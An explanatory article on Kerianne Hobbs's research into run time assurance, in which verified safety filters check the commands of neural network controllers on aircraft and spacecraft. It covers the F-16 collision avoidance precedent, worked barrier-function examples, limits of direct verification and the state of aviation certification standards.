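# Kerianne Hobbs on assuring and certifying learning-enabled aerospace systems

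## What does Hobbs propose, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Kerianne Hobbs is an aerospace engineer who works on the safety of learning-enabled aircraft and spacecraft, which have at least one component produced by machine learning. That component is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many numbers that are adjusted by training, so no engineer writes its rules by hand. Hobbs and her co-authors argue that a neural network can control a safety-critical vehicle even if nobody can verify the network completely, provided that a simpler, verified safety filter checks each command before it reaches the vehicle. The filter passes on safe commands and changes unsafe ones. This technique is called run time assurance because the checking happens while the vehicle operates.

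Hobbs came to the subject from collision avoidance. At the US Air Force Research Laboratory, she worked on automatic collision avoidance for the F-16 fighter from 2011 to 2014 and on verifying autonomous systems from 2012 to 2020, according to the biography for her talk at the University of Houston (2022). Her doctoral dissertation was on run time assurance. In 2020 she started a team working on the safety of aircraft and spacecraft under AI control. "To me, an AI-based autonomous system was pretty much the ultimate challenge," she told Castrejon in *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance*, an article from the laboratory's press office. She now leads research on space vehicle autonomy and trust at The Aerospace Corporation.

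Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) give the fullest account of the method in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial first posted in 2021 and published in *IEEE Control Systems Magazine* in 2023. They see four activities as the largest barrier to autonomous control in airliners, medical devices and nuclear plants. Verification, which is the obstacle for neural networks, establishes whether a system meets its requirements. Validation establishes whether it meets the needs of the people who will use it. A docking controller that kept perfectly to a speed limit could pass verification but fail validation if its designers had set the limit too high. Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence from development, that the system works as intended and has limited vulnerability to uncertainty, hazards and threats. Certification, the goal of Hobbs's proposal, is the finding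 that a system conforms to criteria or standards for its class.

### One failure in a billion hours

These controllers come mostly from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, usually in simulation, to earn as much reward as possible. The result is a neural network control system, which takes in the vehicle's observed state, such as its position and speed, and outputs commands. In *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, Hobbs and Li (2023) point to networks that outperformed human experts at drone racing, and list possible uses from wildfire monitoring to planetary landing. They also explain that engineers call these networks black boxes because the numbers inside, though readable, interact in ways too complex for a person to follow.

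In civil aviation, a catastrophic failure, one that can cause a crash, has to be "extremely improbable", which in practice means about one in a billion flight hours. The obvious way to show that a controller meets this standard is to fly it and count the failures. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023), which Hobbs co-authored, estimates that traditional verification requires "hundreds of billions of hours of testing".

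That figure probably goes back to a study of self-driving cars by RAND, an American policy research institute, and RAND measured testing in miles. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) found that it would take hundreds of millions of miles of road testing, and in some cases hundreds of billions, to establish how reliable autonomous cars are. Its simplest calculation assumes a car that never fails during the test. If R is the probability of driving one mile without a failure, then n failure-free miles support a reliability of R with confidence C = 1 − Rⁿ, which gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R). American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to do that. Estimating the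 death rate to within 20%, rather than just bounding it, would take them 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years.

The mistaken unit matters less than one might expect. At one failure per billion hours, the same formula requires about three billion failure-free flight hours, or some 3,400 years of continuous flight by a hundred aircraft. Estimating the rate to within 10% would take roughly 380 billion hours. So "hundreds of billions of hours" is defensible for civil aviation under a demanding standard of precision, though it is about a hundred times the minimum. Either number rules out flight testing as the sole evidence. Simulated hours are far cheaper, but a network that flies well in simulation may fail on a real vehicle because the simulation left out sensor noise or an actuator that responds late.

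A mathematical proof would avoid the counting because it covers a whole region of possible states at once. Engineers routinely do this for conventional controllers, whose equations are simple enough to analyse. Rowanhill and colleagues call the techniques available for networks immature. Some tools work well on many benchmark problems, with effort that grows only in proportion to the problem's size, but in the worst case the effort grows exponentially. Rowanhill and colleagues think direct proof may one day be feasible for many problems, but that anyone who wants to field a network soon will need another method.

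### The precedent in the F-16

Hobbs's model for that other route is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which contains no neural network. In May 2016 a student pilot flying an F-16 over the Arizona desert lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft went into a dive and dropped at over 400 knots from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor, watching from another jet, ordered him over the radio to recover. As the instructor called for the third time, Auto GCAS took control, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

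The Air Force began fielding the system in autumn 2014, after more than three decades of research. By late 2023, Hobbs and Li credited it with saving 13 pilots in 12 aircraft. The system continually projects the path a recovery would follow from the aircraft's present state, and it starts the recovery when that path, with a buffer added, meets the terrain. The F-16 version has a single manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a pull-up at five times the force of gravity.

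The designers of Auto GCAS ranked their requirements: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report in the tutorial that this order proved critical to the system's acceptance, though they concede that it may seem odd to put a collision avoidance system's purpose last. Under "do no harm", Auto GCAS must stay inactive during aerial refuelling and whenever a subsystem it depends on has failed. With a faulty navigation unit, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Under "do not interfere", it must stay inactive during landings, and the pilot can switch it off altogether. The designers accepted that the system would not prevent a crash in these situations, because they judged a wrong intervention to be worse or because pilots would not have tolerated one.

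To define "do not interfere" numerically, researchers ran a study in 1995 in which pilots flew at the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. After each run, the pilots rated the timing, their anxiety and how aggressive the recovery had been. The researchers measured timing as "time available", which is zero when a recovery would just scrape the ground. From the results, they chose a threshold of 1.5 seconds. If the system activates with less than 1.5 seconds available, an alert pilot would already have acted, so the activation does not count as a nuisance.

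Much of the pilots' trust came from this restraint. One pilot told researchers that a single false fly-up, a sudden climb with no ground in the way, would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Pilots also trusted the recovery because it was the one they had learned in training, so it did not surprise them. A more elaborate system that computed the best escape for each situation would have lost that advantage. Test pilots trusted the system more because they knew it was 98% reliable and had an off switch. They could also choose between two settings, one of which shrinks the safety buffers for low flying but reduces protection.

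### From the pilot to the network

Hobbs's 2022 talk in Houston opened with the Arizona rescue and then, like the tutorial, moved on to controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Nobody can verify a pilot, and no analysis would have shown in advance that this student would stay conscious. Auto GCAS protected him without any model of what pilots do, using only the state of the aircraft, a map of the terrain and a recovery that engineers had already checked. Hobbs and Li therefore draw a single diagram for both cases. A black box issues commands, and a "white box", whose workings engineers know fully, corrects them where necessary. The black box may be a human or a trained network, and the tutorial calls either one the primary controller.

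If that is right, engineers need to verify the filter rather than the network. Hobbs and colleagues conclude in the tutorial that verifying safety gets no harder as the primary controller grows more complex, because the verification does not depend on the controller's internal workings, and that engineers do not have to repeat it when they retrain the network. Hobbs described the idea to Castrejon as a "safety wrapper".

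The analogy has weak points, though. Auto GCAS earned its record by protecting trained pilots from rare lapses, and it guards against only one hazard. A network has no training in airmanship, and a spacecraft under its control may need simultaneous protection from collisions, overheating, an empty battery and a sensor pointed at the Sun. Hobbs told Castrejon that combining several kinds of protection was one of the biggest challenges in the field. The nuisance criterion does not carry over neatly either, because the 1.5 seconds came from human pilots' anxiety, which a network does not have. For the general case, the tutorial offers other measures, such as how often the filter intervenes and how much it changes the command.

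Early tests of neural networks in real aircraft used the human pilot as the backup, the role Auto GCAS plays in the F-16. In May 2024 the Secretary of the Air Force, Frank Kendall, flew in the X-62A VISTA, a modified fighter, while a neural network flew it through dogfighting manoeuvres. Hobbs had explained to Castrejon that engineers keep such test aircraft safe by narrowing the range of permitted speeds and movements to a "sandbox", and that control passes to a human if the aircraft leaves it. Hobbs told Zacharias (2024), in *Agility Matters*, that the flight test made her realise that what she knew about traditional verification and validation "wasn't going to help us use this technology fast".

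### When a filter is the wrong answer

In a sidebar to the tutorial, Hobbs and her co-authors give designers two questions to ask before adding a filter. The first is whether a simple controller could do the job. If it could, or if ordinary simulation and testing give enough confidence, or if engineers can verify the primary controller exhaustively, designers should not add a filter. The second is whether the system is critical to safety or to the mission. If it isn't, a filter may be a needless complication. This leaves a fairly narrow use for filters, in critical systems that only a complex controller can run and where that controller has no conventional path to certification.

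The reason for the caution is that a filter can make a system more expensive and more complex. It adds hardware and software that can fail, and it gives an attacker more to target. It can also increase the testing and evidence that certification requires, even though the method is meant to help with certification. A filter is extra work compared with a simple controller that engineers can already verify, but if the alternative is a network they cannot verify at all, it makes the task possible, though still large.

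Hobbs and colleagues write that run time assurance should raise confidence in safety but is not a substitute for "some level of confidence" in the primary controller. In the same tutorial, they claim that a properly assured filter keeps the whole system safe for all time, whatever the primary controller does. These statements seem to conflict, but the second probably applies to a mathematical model of the vehicle, since they say explicitly that guarantees lapse when the real vehicle departs too far from its model. A network that behaves sensibly most of the time gives the filter fewer chances to be wrong. They do not specify how much confidence in the primary controller is enough.

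Hobbs also treats run time assurance as provisional. She and Li call it the most likely near-term path to certification "until technology advances enough to prove properties of neural network control systems". She told Castrejon that verification methods typically arrive about a decade after the technology they check, and that she hoped filters would serve as a stopgap.

### Proving things about the network itself

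Hobbs has also worked on verifying a neural network's behaviour directly instead of relying on a filter. In 2020 she published a method for verifying one common type of network with Stanley Bak and two other researchers. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes how her laboratory returned to the problem in a three-year programme on autonomous satellites. The team worked with researchers at Stanford to try direct verification on a small docking problem, in which a network steered one spacecraft towards another in two dimensions.

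The researchers proved that the spacecraft would eventually dock from any starting point within a bounded region around the target, and that it would never crash, which they defined as docking above a safe speed. Specialists call the first a liveness property (something good eventually happens) and the second a safety property (something bad never happens). The liveness result is more interesting for judging filters, because direct verification can provide that guarantee and a filter that enforces only safety limits does not. Such a filter could keep a spacecraft at a safe distance forever, breaking no limits but never completing the mission.

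The docking proof was small in scale, however. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues call it a state-of-the-art achievement but say it also shows the limits of current methods, which handle only systems with few inputs and outputs and relatively simple dynamics. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) give much the same assessment in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, writing that formal methods for networks "remain limited to small state spaces and short time horizons" and are impractical for complex spacecraft control.

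Much of the difficulty in verifying control networks comes from the control loop. Every command changes the state from which the network computes the next one, so a proof has to cover every state the vehicle might reach at each step, and the bounds on those states tend to loosen as the steps add up. Network size is a lesser obstacle. The 2026 paper describes typical control networks as having two to six hidden layers of 32 to 512 nodes each, small enough to run on a spacecraft's modest computer. Once trained, they usually stay fixed and give the same output for the same input.

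Because proof is still out of reach for most missions, Hobbs and colleagues propose several protections for the network in the 2026 paper. Ground tests become more realistic in stages, a "watchdog" program predicts when the network is about to perform badly, and the filter, which they now call a safety guardrail, enforces the hard limits. These protections are meant to close what they call the "trust gap", in which operators will not trust an autonomous system that has had too little testing but are reluctant to test it much until they trust it. The filter helps because it lets engineers test a network close to its limits, where they learn the most, with less risk of losing the spacecraft.

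## How does a filter keep an unverified controller safe, and when does it fail?

A safety filter works inside the control loop, the cycle, repeated many times a second, in which a vehicle measures its state, computes a command and acts on it. In each cycle, the primary controller proposes a command, and the filter uses the measured state to check whether the vehicle could still stay safe after carrying it out. The filter then sends either the original command or a changed one to the thrusters or brakes.

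The filter has to look for an escape manoeuvre because a vehicle that breaks no rule now may be unable to avoid breaking one later. In the tutorial, Hobbs and colleagues describe two aircraft in formation that must stay at least 30 metres apart. A wingman slightly more than 30 metres from the leader obeys the rule but may be closing too fast to turn away in time. They therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that breaks no rule now, from the safe set, which contains only the states from which the vehicle can obey the rules for all future time. The limits of the engines and brakes determine how much smaller the safe set is.

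### A car approaching a wall

The tutorial's main worked example is a car driving straight at a wall. The wall is at position 0 and the car at a negative position x, so x = −2 means two units short of the wall. The car's speed towards the wall is v, and the controller can set the acceleration u anywhere from −1 (full braking) to 1. Stopping from speed v under full braking takes a distance of v²/2. The car is therefore safe if v²/2 is no more than the distance left, −x, which rearranges to

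h = −2x − v² ≥ 0 (for v > 0).

The safety margin h is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative once a crash is inevitable. At x = −2 the margin is 4 − v², so the highest safe speed is 2. A car doing 2.1 there hasn't hit anything, so it is still in the constraint set, but no command can prevent a crash.

An active set invariance filter controls how fast this margin shrinks. Under acceleration u, h changes at a rate of −2v(1 + u). The filter accepts a command only if it meets the barrier condition, which in its simplest form is

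−2v(1 + u) + h ≥ 0.

The margin may shrink quickly when it is large, only slowly when it is small, and not at all at zero. Full braking makes the first term zero, so at least one command is always acceptable inside the safe set. If the proposed command fails the test, the filter substitutes the nearest command that passes, which here means capping the acceleration at h/(2v) − 1.

The Simplex architecture outputs either the primary controller's command or the backup controller's. In the tutorial's basic version, the filter predicts the state the car would be in at the next update, a tenth of a second later, if it followed the proposed command. The command goes through if that state is in the safe set; otherwise, the backup controller brakes fully. The table shows the acceleration that each filter sends to the car at x = −2 when the network commands full acceleration, u = 1.

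| Speed v | Active set invariance filter | Simplex filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.5 | −0.42 | 1 |
| 1.8 | −0.79 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 |

At v = 1.8, the Simplex filter still lets the car accelerate, with almost no margin, and one update later it makes the car brake fully. Hobbs and colleagues point out that such abrupt switching can wear out actuators and alarm passengers, and that the output may switch rapidly back and forth between the two controllers. One remedy is a latch, which keeps the backup controller active until a release condition holds. Auto GCAS, for example, holds its pull-up until the aircraft's path is clear of the ground.

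The active set invariance filter is smoother but intervenes earlier. It makes the smallest change to the command that meets the barrier condition, which is stricter than requiring the system to stay in the safe set for the next tenth of a second. Designers can loosen the condition by replacing h with 5h, but the filter then cuts the request at v = 1.8 only to about 0.06 and has to brake harder later. Hobbs told AFMC Command News that her dissertation dealt mostly with switching and that the field was making more advances in optimisation, where the filter looks for "something that's as close to what it wants to do as possible".

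### Why retraining needs no new proof

The car never hits the wall if it starts in the safe set. At each update, at least one command will keep the car in that set, and the filter sends only such commands. The car is therefore still in the safe set at the next update, and at every update after that. This proof requires nothing of the primary controller except that it output some command, so it would hold even if the controller were a random number generator. Retraining the controller changes how often the filter intervenes, but the proof still holds.

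*Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a paper on robots that improve their own control software, is more demanding. It calls for checking detection errors, response delays and the feasibility of recovery together after any change to the controller, the monitor or the backup. The two positions are compatible. The proof covers every state in the model, but the evidence that the model and sensors are accurate comes from the states engineers have tested, and a retrained network may take the vehicle into states they haven't tested.

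### When the model is wrong

Suppose the car's real brakes are 20% weaker than the filter's model assumes. Full braking then gives a deceleration of 0.8, and stopping from v = 2 takes 2²/(2 × 0.8) = 2.5 units. The filter allows that speed only 2 units from the wall, so the car hits the wall at a speed of about 0.9. The filter worked as designed, but its safety proof assumed the stronger brakes.

The usual solution is to design for the worst case. If the engineers assume a deceleration of 0.8, the highest safe speed at x = −2 falls to about 1.79 and the car stops in time. A robust filter generalizes this by adding an unknown disturbance to the model and requiring the barrier condition to hold for every disturbance within stated bounds. If the bounds form a flat-sided shape such as a box, the filter needs to check only the corners. *Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic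 Assumptions* (Abate, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter that restricts where a spacecraft points despite disturbance torques. In a laboratory test at Georgia Tech, people with a joystick acted as the unverified controller, and the filter kept the sensor from pointing into a forbidden cone.

A worst-case filter gives up performance even on days when the brakes are fine. van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, a paper that Hobbs co-wrote, reduce this cost by estimating the disturbance during operation, from the gap between how the vehicle moves and how the model says it should. With one simple estimator, the error in the estimate at time t is at most

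δe^(−λt) + (r/λ)(1 − e^(−λt)),

where δ is the largest possible disturbance, r is the fastest rate at which it can change and λ is the speed of the estimator. The bound starts at δ, which is the worst case, and moves towards r/λ, which is zero for a steady disturbance. The filter can therefore start cautiously and relax as the estimate improves. The proof requires engineers to know δ and r in advance, and this estimator also needs a perfect measurement of the vehicle's state. The paper suggests taking the bounds from simulation or test data, so a disturbance larger than any in the data could still break the guarantee.

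Sensor error causes a similar problem. If the car is at −2 but its sensor reads −2.2, the filter allows a speed of about 2.1, which is too fast. A buffer as large as the worst sensor error would fix this but would again reduce performance somewhat. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) instead describes filters that account for uncertainty about the vehicle's true state. Their guarantee is only probabilistic, but better estimation makes them less cautious. For sensors that fail outright, the tutorial recommends monitors that check whether data keep arriving and the values are reasonable.

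Safety is harder to ensure when a vehicle needs machine learning to perceive its surroundings, as a self-driving car does. The simple monitors that engineers can verify perceive less than the networks they check. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) call the monitors' limited performance a major bottleneck. They propose letting the monitor use the network's outputs, which these systems normally forbid, and derive conditions under which the safety guarantee still holds. Lui Sha, one of the originators of the Simplex architecture, is a co-author.

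The filter and the network may also be wrong in the same way. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) argues for keeping the check on commands separate from the choice of plan, because a planner and its model of the world may share an error. By the same reasoning, if the simulator that trained the network overstates how well the vehicle brakes, and the filter's designers take their braking figure from that simulator, the network will have learned to brake too late and the filter will not correct it.

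### Finding the safe set

A line of algebra gives the safe set for the car, but computing the set may be intractable for a vehicle with many state variables and limited thrust. Engineers then often have to use a much smaller set, which restricts the primary controller more than safety requires.

A precomputed backup manoeuvre avoids much of this work. The filter simulates the manoeuvre from the present state and checks that it breaks no rule and ends somewhere known to be safe, such as a parked position for a car or a circling pattern for an aeroplane. If so, the present state is safe. Auto GCAS works this way. The method works well in changing surroundings because it doesn't require recomputing a whole set of safe states, but a longer simulated manoeuvre is more sensitive to errors in the model.

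An active set invariance filter of this kind can also need a lot of computing. For a state with n variables, it must solve n + n² differential equations at every update, as van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025) note in *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs*. That is 6 equations for the car but 182 for a spacecraft whose position, orientation and motion take 13 numbers to describe. The paper replaces the optimisation with a formula for the best mixture of the primary and backup commands. On the car example, the formula gave the same result as the full method with much less computing.

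*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) analyses each controller's recovery behaviour in advance and uses that analysis to build the safe region during operation. Building the region took 0.028 milliseconds on average, out of a 50-millisecond control cycle. The worst case was 4.13 milliseconds, about 150 times the average. That still fits in the cycle, but the worst case is what matters because a safety-critical system has to meet its deadline every time. The paper says the gap between the average and the worst case needs investigation.

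### Fourteen constraints at once

A filter enforces only the constraints that its designers wrote down, however good its model is. The car's filter would not protect a pedestrian standing in front of the wall. The tutorial quotes a description of specification as "difficult, unglamorous, and arguably the biggest bottleneck" in verifying autonomous systems. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most driving filters check for collisions and for leaving the road, but that a command can pass both checks and still make it impossible to reach a required checkpoint on the remaining budget.

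Hobbs's most ambitious attempt at a full set of constraints was for one satellite inspecting another, in STARS, the programme that also produced the docking proof. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues count 14 constraints, though their list has 11 entries. They initially derived them from a hazard analysis. Several constraints govern movement. The inspecting satellite must not collide with anything, must slow down as it approaches, must not stray too far, and must drift clear of its target if its thrusters fail. Others protect the satellite's own health, including limits on temperature, battery charge and fuel use, and a ban on pointing sensitive instruments at the Sun.

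An active set invariance filter handles most of these constraints together. Each constraint adds a barrier condition, and the filter searches for the smallest change to the command that satisfies them all. The team could not express the fuel limit in this form, so they gave it a switching filter instead. The alternative is to use a separate filter for each hazard. Separate filters are easier to verify one at a time, but their responses can conflict. In the tutorial's example, an aircraft avoiding a collision with the ground may leave its permitted airspace.

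A filter can enforce all its constraints at once only if some action satisfies every one of them, and there may be no such action. Full braking always satisfied the car's single constraint, but a satellite might have to turn its panels towards the Sun to charge its battery when the same turn would expose a sensor. The STARS interface let operators rank the constraints and switch some off, which suggests that the designers expected conflicts.

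The team tested the combined network and filter on real drones that flew as if they were satellites in orbit. The system stayed on task and within its constraints despite disturbances and noisy measurements. The team also ran the software on commercial and radiation-tolerant processors. The networks and most versions of the filter always finished in well under 2 milliseconds, out of the 100 available at ten updates a second. The team did not test radiation-hardened processors, the toughest class of space processor, which are usually slower.

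### Who checks the checker?

If a vehicle relies on a filter for safety, an error in the filter can be fatal. Hobbs and colleagues raise this problem and note that adding another filter to check each one would never end. They answer that a filter can be simple enough to verify by ordinary means. This is the main attraction of the Simplex architecture, where the switching logic is short and engineers plan the backup manoeuvre in advance.

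Engineers can also verify the parts separately and then combine the results. Each part's output is guaranteed under stated assumptions about its input. For example, a navigation unit might be guaranteed to give the aircraft's position to within five metres. The program that predicts the recovery path might then be guaranteed accurate to within, say, 20 metres, provided the position is that accurate, and the monitor's guarantee depends on the prediction's accuracy. If each guarantee satisfies the next part's assumptions, engineers can prove a property of the whole system. But if the navigation unit is off by ten metres, none of the later guarantees hold, even though no other part has failed.

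The backup controller does not need verification if the filter checks each new escape path before relying on it and keeps the last path that passed. A poor path then reduces performance but not safety, so even a neural network can propose the paths. The prediction and the check still have to be right, and software can help prove that they are. In *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, Shojaei (2026) presents a spacecraft filter that enforces nine formal rules, and confirms with an automated proof tool that its predictor is sound. A proof about an algorithm does not cover mistakes in the code or faults in the processor, which need separate evidence.

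### What a network learns behind a filter

Engineers can also use a filter during training to keep a vehicle from damaging itself while its controller learns, but this affects what the controller learns. Hamilton, Dunlap, Johnson and Hobbs compared different rewards and different ways of including the filter in training in an ablation study, which tests the effect of one ingredient at a time. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues summarise the result as showing that a filter can guide a network towards safe and successful behaviour. But unless the reward penalises each intervention, the network learns to enter risky states and depend on the filter to take over.

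If a network trains behind the filter without a penalty for interventions, it can keep the car at full acceleration all the way to the wall, because the filter always brakes in time. If engineers then remove the filter, the car crashes. When training penalizes interventions, the network gets more reward by slowing down on its own.

I think dependence on the filter is harmful even if the filter stays on, because a dependent network spends much of its time near the edge of the safe set, where the failures described earlier, such as weak brakes or a bad position reading, cause a crash. Dependence also uses more computing time. In the STARS processor tests, the filter finished sooner when the network's commands were already safe. The penalty still cannot replace the filter, because it is hard to weigh against the other rewards and does not guarantee safety once the vehicle is operating.

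### When the filter blocks a recovery

A filter can also intervene against a controller that was about to succeed. Shojaei studied this in a simulated spacecraft whose controller adapts to faults. For faults within its training range, the controller recovered from 97.8% of those that reversed an actuator's direction and 94.4% of those that changed its strength. But the controller has to identify the fault in flight, and the spacecraft may appear out of control while it does so. A filter that latches into a safe holding mode at that point can block a controller that would have recovered.

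Shojaei's remedy is to have the filter give the controller time to adapt and step in if recovery takes longer than a limit calibrated on earlier runs. With this change, the controller stayed in command 94.5% of the time, and the filter still caught cases where the controller was not recovering.

A calibrated deadline gives a weaker kind of guarantee than the car's filter. The filter depends on a proof about every state in the model, whereas the deadline depends on statistics from past runs, which may not resemble the next fault. A retrained version of the controller scored only 57 to 67% on faults outside the range in its training. *Who Improves the Robot?* notes that, in another monitor, this type of calibration limits false alarms on successful runs but does not guarantee that the monitor will detect a failure or that its intervention will be safe.

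## What evidence would certify a neural network behind a filter?

An airworthiness authority judges the evidence for each criterion on a list, so a proof that a filter keeps a modelled car off a wall is not enough to show that an aircraft is airworthy. For US military aircraft, that list is MIL-HDBK-516C, a Department of Defense handbook from 2014. *Bridging the Gap*, by Rowanhill and colleagues, including Hobbs, works out how a neural network behind an active set invariance filter might satisfy the handbook's criteria.

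The handbook's criteria assume a controller simple enough to check directly. Engineers verify certain properties of the controller (C) and of the vehicle (V), and infer that the aircraft has the safety properties it needs (P):

C and V, therefore P.

Nobody can establish C for a complex network, so Rowanhill and colleagues propose a different inference:

C′ and R and V′, therefore P.

R stands for the verified properties of the filter, while C′ and V′ are simpler properties of the controller and the vehicle. The "therefore" is inductive in both cases, so the evidence supports the conclusion without making it certain. Reviewers know the old inference so well that the handbook never spells it out. They would have no reason to accept the new one unless the applicant explained it, and Rowanhill and colleagues explain it with an assurance argument. Such an argument has a claim about the system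 at the top, the smaller claims that would jointly justify it below, and the evidence for each smaller claim at the bottom. British authorities already use these arguments for nuclear plants and military aircraft.

### Two criteria and 51 pieces of evidence

The team examined the handbook's sections on system safety (14) and computer systems (15), and kept the handbook's method of showing compliance where it was feasible. They found only two criteria that a network could not readily meet. Criterion 14.3.3 requires evaluating whether the software contributes to hazards, and 15.2.3 requires a plan for verifying all the system's functions. For a complex network, meeting either one would mean checking all of its behaviour.

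Their argument for these criteria starts from the claim that the network and filter together are safe even when the network outputs an unsafe command. Tests on representative scenarios support this claim directly but cannot establish it. The rest of the support comes from the filter's design, through the same update-by-update proof used for the car. The applicant must also show that the filter can satisfy all the conditions at the same time and that the software implements the algorithm correctly.

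Rowanhill and colleagues count 51 pieces of evidence, although their own breakdown by type adds up to 55. Proofs and other mathematical analyses are the largest group, with 11. To show that a barrier condition is correct, for example, an applicant would need

- a written safety constraint, reviewed by peers and signed off by the authority;
- a model of the vehicle's motion, checked against a more detailed simulation;
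- a table of limits on outside disturbances, checked against the literature and by experts;
- plots of the vehicle's response in ordinary conditions, in corner cases and outside its normal range.

A filter designed for stronger brakes than the real ones should fail at the second item, provided the detailed simulation uses the correct braking strength. Very little of the evidence concerns the network, so most of it should still apply after the network is retrained.

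The argument meets criterion 14.3.3 only in part, because it covers only the hazards that the filter's constraints prevent. Rowanhill and colleagues list no limitation for 15.2.3, which seems generous because that criterion covers all functions, and a filter that prevents collisions is no evidence that the network can carry out its mission. They also ran out of time to analyse other important sections, including 4 and 6, which deal with systems and control behaviour. They analysed an abstract design, and no authority approved an aircraft as part of the work. Dillsaver, Clark and Zhang had already argued in 2017 that a switching filter could satisfy the handbook in a simpler case, that of a basic adaptive controller.

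### Unsafe commands from the filter

The evidence list includes a hazard analysis, which much the same team had begun in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022). Analysts use systems theoretic process analysis to look for accidents that arise from the way parts interact, even if no part has broken. They ask what would happen if each signal between two parts were wrong, missing, early or late.

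The team applied the method to a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash. A network would steer a wingman into formation with a crewed lead aircraft, and a filter would prevent collisions and keep the wingman inside the test range. The wingman would be either the X-62A VISTA or a modified Learjet, with a safety pilot on board.

Hobbs and colleagues found many ways the filter itself could send an unsafe command. It might receive a false position report, finish its calculation too late, or use an incorrectly entered separation distance. It might also output a speed in feet per second to a component that expects knots, which would then treat a command of 500 feet per second (296 knots) as 500 knots. The proposed remedies are ordinary engineering, such as duplicate computation, a shared clock, and checks that values are reasonable.

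The analysis also gives a good idea of what C′, the simpler properties of the controller, would contain. The network must stay synchronized with the filter's clock, output a default value if it fails, and report its faults to the pilot. An engineer can check these properties without knowing whether the network flies well.

The filter does not cover every hazard. A wingman that lingers in the lead's jet wash, the turbulent air behind its engines, can lose control, and the filter does not account for jet wash. The team treated avoiding it, keeping the lead in sight, and closing smoothly as "soft" constraints. The network learns to respect these through penalties in training, and the safety pilot watches for violations. Part of the safety case therefore still depends on how the network was trained.

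It depends even more on the pilot, whom the team describes as the last line of safety. A pilot can look out of the window and notice that an instrument is wrong, which gives the aircraft a source of information independent of its sensors. On an uncrewed aircraft, something else would have to do the pilot's job, and the applicant would need evidence for that too. Hobbs and colleagues say their analysis covers only part of what an operational system would require.

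### What the civil rules ask for

The main civil standard for airborne software, DO-178C, requires developers to trace each piece of source code to a requirement. If a docking controller must stay below a speed limit, an inspector can find the lines that compare the speed with the limit. A neural network's code is mostly a short routine for multiplying and adding numbers, which a developer can easily trace and test. But the network's behaviour comes from numbers set during training. Even a small control network with two hidden layers of 32 nodes has 1,024 of these between those layers alone, and none corresponds to the speed limit.

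A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, has worked on this problem since 2019. Its first publication, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, analysed why existing standards "cannot be reliably used" for AI. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee's slide deck for a meeting with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes the standard meant to fill this gap. The standard centres on learning assurance, evidence that developers controlled the data, training and testing used to develop a model.

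The first issue of the draft covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed once in service. Reinforcement learning is left to a second issue. The first issue also applies only up to level C on the civil scale of software rigour, which runs from E, where a failure has no effect on safety, up to A, where it could be catastrophic. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments and aiming to publish in June 2026, while EUROCAE had listed a target of 31 December 2026.

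The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also wants assurance of the learning process. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) writes that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". The agency's first proposed rules, published in November 2025, cover AI that assists people or works in a team with them and leave reinforcement learning for later, according to *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, Avionics and Testing Innovations' repost of the agency's announcement. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that comments closed in March 2026 and that the agency had yet to respond to them in September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

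EASA's rules do not yet cover reinforcement learning. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft concept paper that adds it to the agency's guidance, along with "advanced automation", in which the human may be remote or absent. Comments on the draft closed in August.

The industry standard ASTM F3269 comes closest to Hobbs's position. It was first published in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and extended to aircraft systems generally in 2021. It describes how to bound a complex function with run time assurance, so that safety depends on the monitor and the recovery function, and developers need not assure the complex function to the same standard. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance is a plan rather than a rule, and it does not settle what evidence certification would require. It separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and recommends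 starting with low-risk uses.

### Filter or learning process?

The best reason to rely on a filter is that learning assurance can't deliver the certainty that flight control needs. In the committee's own slides, safety in machine learning means meeting set performance thresholds with an accepted rate of error. That may be good enough for a function whose failure is a nuisance, but no test set could show a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. Learning assurance also fits reinforcement learning badly. It usually involves checking whether the data are representative and correctly labelled, but a reinforcement learner has no fixed set of labelled data. It generates its training data by acting in a simulator, so the quality of the simulator matters most.

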